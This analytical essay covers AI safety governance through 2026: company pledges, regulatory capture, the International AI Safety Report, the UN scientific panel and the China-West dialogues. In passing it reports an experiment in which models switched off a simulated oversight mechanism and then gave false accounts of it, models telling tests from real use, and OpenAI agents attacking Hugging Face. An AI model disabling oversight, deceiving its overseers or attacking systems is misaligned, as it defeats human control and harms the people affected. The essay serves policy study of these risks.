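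The promise to stop has fared worst. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to let it adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a safety report on it. The company replied that it was keeping its commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had been the first to promise such a pause, withdrew its promise to halt training unilaterally whenever its safeguards lagged behind its models, arguing that stopping alone while others carried on would not make the world safer. Because it gave its reasons publicly, as the Seoul text requires, it could fairly claim to have followed the procedure, although it had given up the substance of the commitment.

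### New promises in 2026

President Trump's administration also chose voluntary commitments after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, promising internal controls and independent audits. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Basu (2026) sums up the terms in part as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

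The accord at first had no deadlines. In December the companies accepted some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each is to form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board-level review. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

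President Macron gathered governments and companies for the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text, which builds on the Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments. Developers promise to disclose known risks and, "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", to support outside evaluation. They also promise mechanisms to shut models down, including during training and internal use, which the White House and Seoul texts covered less explicitly. Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers, and everyone is to share warnings of serious incidents.

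The Call has no deadlines or thresholds. In Seoul, companies agreed to stop under conditions they would define in advance, but in Paris they agreed only to have the means of stopping. They also promised to comply with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, which commits them to little in countries without such standards. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacked teeth, and notes the absence of shared risk limits.

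The list of signatories was still changing after the meeting. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies. A day later, the Dutch list added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and omitted the Japanese firm Sakana AI, leaving nine countries and nine companies. Canada's copy calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds one word, "verification". The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

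Companies signed another text in early December. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI accepted ten Dumfries House Principles, which the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, had drafted after King Charles III brought the parties together. It is unclear whether the principles are binding.

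### Do company staff fit Haas's definition?

The safety staff who ran the tests have most of the four features of an epistemic community. They want to prevent catastrophe, they believe that more capable models bring new dangers, and they share the aim of tying safeguards to models' abilities. Evaluations also give them a common test of validity that can prove someone wrong, which the wider safety movement lacked.

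But AI companies' staff do not control what their employers do with their results. In the week before the Seoul summit, Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's work on controlling highly capable AI, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI disregarded staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face attack. Some AI staff, like the chemical company's scientists in the ozone negotiations, have put their findings before their employer's interests, usually by leaving or talking to reporters.

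The changes to the scaling policies are a better test, since Haas looked at how people respond to contrary evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic loosened their promises for a business reason, what competitors might do, and neither argued that the dangers had turned out smaller. Lobbyists and policy chiefs such as Makanju and Nick Clegg, who represented OpenAI and Meta at Seoul, fit Haas's definition poorly because they spoke for their employers.

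METR fits best. It takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits, and it needs the companies' permission to test unreleased models. The community around it is also small. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued for scaling policies while at Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in early 2025, and his wife is the company's president. Jack Clark, who represented OpenAI in the OECD's expert group, later left to co-found Anthropic. Such overlap is natural among people who share beliefs, but it makes it hard to identify an evaluator, funder or company that supplied the idea independently of the others.

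### Regulatory capture and the argument from knowledge

Regulatory capture happens when rule-makers come to serve the industry their rules are meant to restrain. In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about it for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Fifteen pointed to agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials take up, and 13 to direct advocacy. The interviewees worried mostly that capture would lead to weak rules or none. The commitments seem to fit that concern, because companies promised things that the best of them already did, exempted models already on sale and kept the power to set their own limits.

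Defenders reply that only the companies had the necessary knowledge. Even Britain's government employed almost no frontier AI researchers in mid-2023, and no government could have designed a test for a model it had never seen. Trump made a version of this argument in September 2026, when he told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models".

Their knowledge explains who designed the tests, but not why the companies also choose the thresholds, why the White House pledges did not cover existing products, or why no one is penalized for breaking a promise. Governments could have decided those things without understanding how a model works, just as they set speed limits without building cars. The argument has also weakened because Britain's AI Security Institute and METR can now run demanding tests of their own when companies let them.

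Capture only partly explains why the pledges were mild. Politicians also could not pass a law, or did not want one. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023. Critics suspected that he wanted to shut out smaller rivals, but whatever his motive, Congress did not create the agency. Many of the experts who welcomed the commitments also wanted regulation. Paul Scharre wrote in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the pledges "must lead towards future binding regulations". The Center for AI Safety expressed the same hope in *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, and Yoshua Bengio told the British government in 2024 that other regulatory measures would have to accompany the Seoul commitments.

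The code of practice under the EU's AI Act, published in July 2025, requires a safety framework with stated risk levels, and a California law from that September requires the largest developers to publish and follow one. Both are modeled on the companies' scaling policies but add a regulator who can punish breaches. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the European code, but Meta, which had signed the Seoul commitments, refused.

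## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel

Most of the evidence behind the companies' promises came from the companies themselves or from testers who needed their permission. Governments have asked outside scientists to summarize what researchers know about advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio leads the team that writes the International AI Safety Report, which the countries at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned. In 2026 a panel of 40 experts began similar work for the United Nations on a wider range of subjects. Of the nine cases, this one comes closest to Haas's model, in which officials who do not understand a technical problem turn to specialists who do.

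### Who writes the safety report

Britain chose Bengio, one of the world's most respected computer scientists, to chair the work. But he had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement earlier in 2023, so governments that did not share his fears needed some assurance about the process.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes how the report is written and reviewed. A team of 33 writers produces early drafts, and outside specialists comment on them. A fuller draft then goes to an advisory panel, senior researchers, civil society groups and companies. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated one panel member. The writers accept the comments they find appropriate, and Bengio has final responsibility, so a government can criticise a sentence but cannot remove it. In return, no government has to agree with the result,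 and the writers recommend no policies.

Open disagreement among specialists weakens their influence on officials, as Haas noted. Bengio's team handles such disagreement by recording both sides. The 2026 International AI Safety Report says that some experts think human extinction is a plausible result of losing control of AI, while others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the danger in time. The report takes no side and describes loss of control as a risk with uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity.

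The team has also included sceptics. Deborah Raji, who had criticised proposals to license AI developers, helped write the 2025 edition. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who argues that AI is a normal technology, worked on the 2026 edition. The interim edition of May 2024 included a dissent from Ireland's nominee, who feared its language made the outlook seem bleak whatever governments did.

The writing team still leans towards the AI safety community. About a quarter of the 2026 writers worked for small organisations concerned mainly with the risks of advanced AI, such as Apollo Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI. None listed an African or Latin American institution as an employer. The American nominee in 2024 and 2025 was Saif Khan, whose research at Georgetown preceded the chip controls. The 2026 list of governments includes China but not the United States.

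### What the three editions concluded

| Risk | Interim, May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | No clear evidence that AI helped more than the internet | In one test, a model's plans beat those of experts with doctorates 72% of the time | Several developers could not rule out that new models would help novices |
| Cyberattacks | No substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated attacks | AI could find and exploit some software flaws by itself | Criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in real operations |
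| Loss of control | Current systems lack the abilities; experts disagree about future ones | The same, with opinions from "implausible" to "likely" | The same, but safety tests have become less reliable |

The International AI Safety Report changed its judgements on misuse as evidence came in, as Haas expected members of an epistemic community to do. Its judgement on loss of control hardly changed, because the experts disagree mainly about systems that do not exist yet.

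The 2026 edition made that disagreement easier to test by setting out three conditions for loss of control. AI systems would need abilities that could defeat human oversight, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity. People who disagree about the outcome can still agree on what evidence bears on each condition, which gives them something like the common tests of validity that the wider AI safety community lacked. Using evidence up to December 2025, the report found early signs of the abilities in laboratories. In one experiment, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" switched off a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Models had also become better at telling a test from real use, so a dangerous ability might not show up before release.

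The *International AI Safety Report* concluded that AI agents could not yet operate independently for as long as loss-of-control scenarios require. Five months after its publication, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack was not a permanent loss of control, but it shows how quickly a yearly assessment can become outdated. Bengio's team had already begun issuing shorter updates between editions. The November 2025 update covered technical safeguards, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*.

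The first two editions also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition dropped these subjects to focus on risks from the most capable systems, partly because the new UN panel would cover them. The concerns of safety researchers and those of ethicists are now covered partly in separate official assessments.

### From an advisory body to a UN panel

In 2018, four years before ChatGPT's release, Canada and France proposed a global scientific panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The proposal became the Global Partnership on AI, a much looser body.

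UN Secretary-General António Guterres revived the idea through a 39-member High-level Advisory Body, which he appointed six days before the Bletchley summit. James Manyika of Google and Carme Artigas, a Spanish minister, co-chaired it. Members included Mira Murati of OpenAI, Jaan Tallinn of the Future of Life Institute, and three of the experts who had drafted UNESCO's Recommendation. In September 2024 the body reported that 118 countries had taken part in none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. It recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and five other measures, including a global fund. It considered an international AI agency but did not recommend creating one yet.

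Governments accepted the panel and the dialogue that same month in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on technology. The General Assembly created both in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, according to a Fudan University analysis. This is one of the clearest cases in AI governance of expert advice leading to a new institution, although Guterres, who chose the advisers, already favoured a larger role for the UN. States limited both bodies to non-military matters, so the panel cannot assess autonomous weapons.

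In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. An American diplomat objected that AI governance was not a matter for the UN to dictate. Two Americans nevertheless sit on the panel. The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote its preliminary report in three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. The members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and none has to endorse every sentence. They presented their findings on 6 and 7 July in Geneva, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The organisers did not intend the meeting to produce a treaty, according to GDN Online, a Bahraini news site. The next session is in New York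 in May 2027, according to the United Nations (2026), and will draw on the panel's next annual report.

### The two bodies compared

The UN divides its members into five regional groups. The western one includes the United States, Canada, Australia and Israel.

| Regional group | Countries advising on the 2026 safety report | Members of the UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 3 | 8 |
| Asia-Pacific | 9 | 10 |
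| Eastern Europe | 1 | 3 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3 | 4 |
| Western Europe and others | 13 | 15 |

Africa accounts for 20% of the UN panel's members and about 10% of the countries advising Yoshua Bengio on the International AI Safety Report. The difference in influence is larger than the difference in these shares, because the UN members write their own report, while the national nominees on the safety report only comment on a draft.

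The UN panel also draws on more disciplines. Most members are computer scientists, but others include the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh and Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's lives online. The panel's report covers farming, schools, children's rights and the thousands of languages that AI systems handle badly. In one example, machine translation into Tigrinya, spoken in Eritrea and Ethiopia, rendered "smallpox" as "syphilis". The panel's mandate covers opportunities as well as risks, which suits governments that worry more about missing out on AI than about losing control of it.

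The two bodies overlap. Bengio leads both, and three more members of the UN panel worked on the 2026 safety report: Balaraman Ravindran as India's nominee, and Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf as senior advisers. The UN panel cited the safety report repeatedly and adopted its term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting before the evidence is good and waiting until it may be too late. Agreement between the two bodies is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between independent bodies would be.

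The UN panel's text is more alarming about loss of control than the International AI Safety Report. The panel wrote that the risk grows significantly as AI agents gain more freedom to act, and that current oversight cannot manage it adequately. Its mandate includes recording scientific disagreement, but these passages do not mention the experts who consider such scenarios implausible. The panel had newer evidence than Bengio's team and much less space.

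The UN panel cited work from the AI safety community to support its statement that reliable ways of keeping control of highly autonomous systems remain underdeveloped. The work was a 2015 paper on corrigibility, the property that makes an AI let people correct it or switch it off. Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of the paper's four authors, and his Machine Intelligence Research Institute published it.

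### Dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists

Some of the same people had already tried to reach agreement without governments. In October 2023 Bengio, Stuart Russell and two Tsinghua University computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, met at Ditchley Park in England for the first International Dialogue on AI Safety. They called on AI developers and public funders to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. Yao, Zhang and Russell later became senior advisers to the safety report.

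The second dialogue, in Beijing in March 2024, produced a list of red lines. The signatories said no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek power unduly, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers. In Venice that September, participants asked governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies. A meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 dealt with keeping advanced systems aligned and under human control.

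The clearest sign that the Beijing meeting may have influenced an official Chinese text came six months later. In September 2024, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which warns that AI might in future acquire resources on its own, replicate itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. A second version, in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Two of the listed dangers match the Beijing red lines. One signatory, Xue Lan, had chaired the government's expert committee on AI governance, so the meeting could have influenced the framework through him.

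This does not prove that the wording came from the dialogue. Self-replication was already in the White House pledges and the Hiroshima code, and Chinese scholars had written about superintelligence in the Beijing AI Principles of 2019. The committee has not published its drafts. The dialogues probably made these concerns safer for Chinese officials to adopt, because some of China's most eminent scientists had publicly endorsed them.

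### What the climate panel had

The usual model for scientific advice to governments is the IPCC, which two UN agencies founded in 1988. David Cash and colleagues argued in *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (2003) that people act on scientific information when they find it credible, relevant to their decisions and fairly produced. The IPCC's procedures help with all three.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has its authors review published research over several years and give probability terms fixed meanings, so that "likely" means a chance of at least 66%. Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, with the authors present to reject wording that contradicts the science. This is slow, and oil exporters have used it to argue for weaker language, but afterwards a government can't easily dispute a sentence it has approved. The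 first assessment, in 1990, also fed into the climate convention of 1992, whose parties have asked for further reports since.

Researchers on AI lack several of these advantages:

- There is no agreed measure of danger comparable to the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. Training compute is the nearest thing, and it is a poor guide to risk.
- Climate data are mostly public, while AI companies hold much of the evidence about their own models. The UN panel pointed out that government experts mainly receive the test results that developers choose to share.
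- Climate scientists have used common scenarios for decades. The 2026 safety report includes four from the OECD for AI up to 2030, which range from stagnation to acceleration.
- No treaty body has to respond to either report.

Line-by-line approval is harder to judge. The climate panel's design owed much to the American government, which in the 1980s wanted officials to have more control over the scientific advice. Haas wrote in 2004 that scientific consensus has more influence when scientists form it at some distance from politics, and he thought the climate panel was too close to governments. By that standard the AI bodies are better designed. But without line-by-line approval, no government has committed itself to their findings, and approval would be difficult in any case while the United States rejects the UN's role.

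### What governments have done with the reports

Many governments welcome these assessments. Ministers at Seoul welcomed the interim edition, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) presents the latest edition to Australian readers and names the country's nominee. Ministers also interpret the findings in their own way, which Acharya would call localisation. In forewords to the 2026 edition, Britain's AI minister connected shared understanding with trust and adoption, while India's technology minister connected safety with inclusion and fair access to computing power.

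There is less evidence of action, and it involves the report's writers as much as its text. Bengio chaired one of the working groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily sign to show that they meet the AI Act's binding duties. In California, a group advising Governor Newsom cited the safety report in June 2025, and legislators drew on the group's advice for the law on frontier developers passed that September. Two of the group's lead writers, Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, are also among the 2026 writers of Bengio's report. These are the channels Haas described, although the EU code and the California law also drew on the companies' own safety policies.

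There is also evidence on the other side. The January 2025 edition appeared twelve days before the Paris summit, where governments paid less attention to safety than they had at Bletchley. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, had no nominee in 2026, so its government has no formal part in the work.

Some researchers fear that assessment can replace action. At Bletchley, governments commissioned a report and put off proposals for compulsory safety checks. Stephen Casper, one of the safety report's writers, and two colleagues argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding strong evidence before regulating can lead governments to neglect real risks, as it did with tobacco and fossil fuels. They recommended rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to document models and report incidents. The climate record supports their concern, because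 carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60% since the IPCC's first report.

With the ozone treaty, by contrast, governments agreed in 1987 to cut the chemicals responsible before scientists had fully explained the hole over Antarctica, and then used regular assessments to tighten the cuts. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting early can also entrench measures that do not work, and compute thresholds began to look dated within two years. Casper's proposal avoids much of that problem, because a reporting rule can be useful even if regulators have misjudged the danger.

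### Guterres's call for a framework

Guterres has used the panel's findings to argue against waiting. When he launched its report on 1 July 2026, he told governments that "we can no longer say we did not know" (United Nations, 2026). Bengio was more direct in person than the panel's mandate allows him to be in writing. According to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, he said that commercial and geopolitical interests were largely setting the speed and direction of AI, and called for a coordinated, democratic approach.

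On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres urged governments to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses. He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that governments should use the panel and the dialogue to agree on baselines for frontier AI and ways to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

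The safety researchers' concern has reached the UN's highest official, but the governments in Barbados also had other priorities. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said participants wanted support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They also asked for shared regional pools of AI chips so that poorer countries could build their own systems. A framework that offered only controls would probably attract few of these governments.

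Guterres's proposal has no negotiating body yet. The dialogue meets once before his deadline, in May 2027, and so far its task has been discussion. Britain is seeking its own agreement through the G20. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to negotiate.
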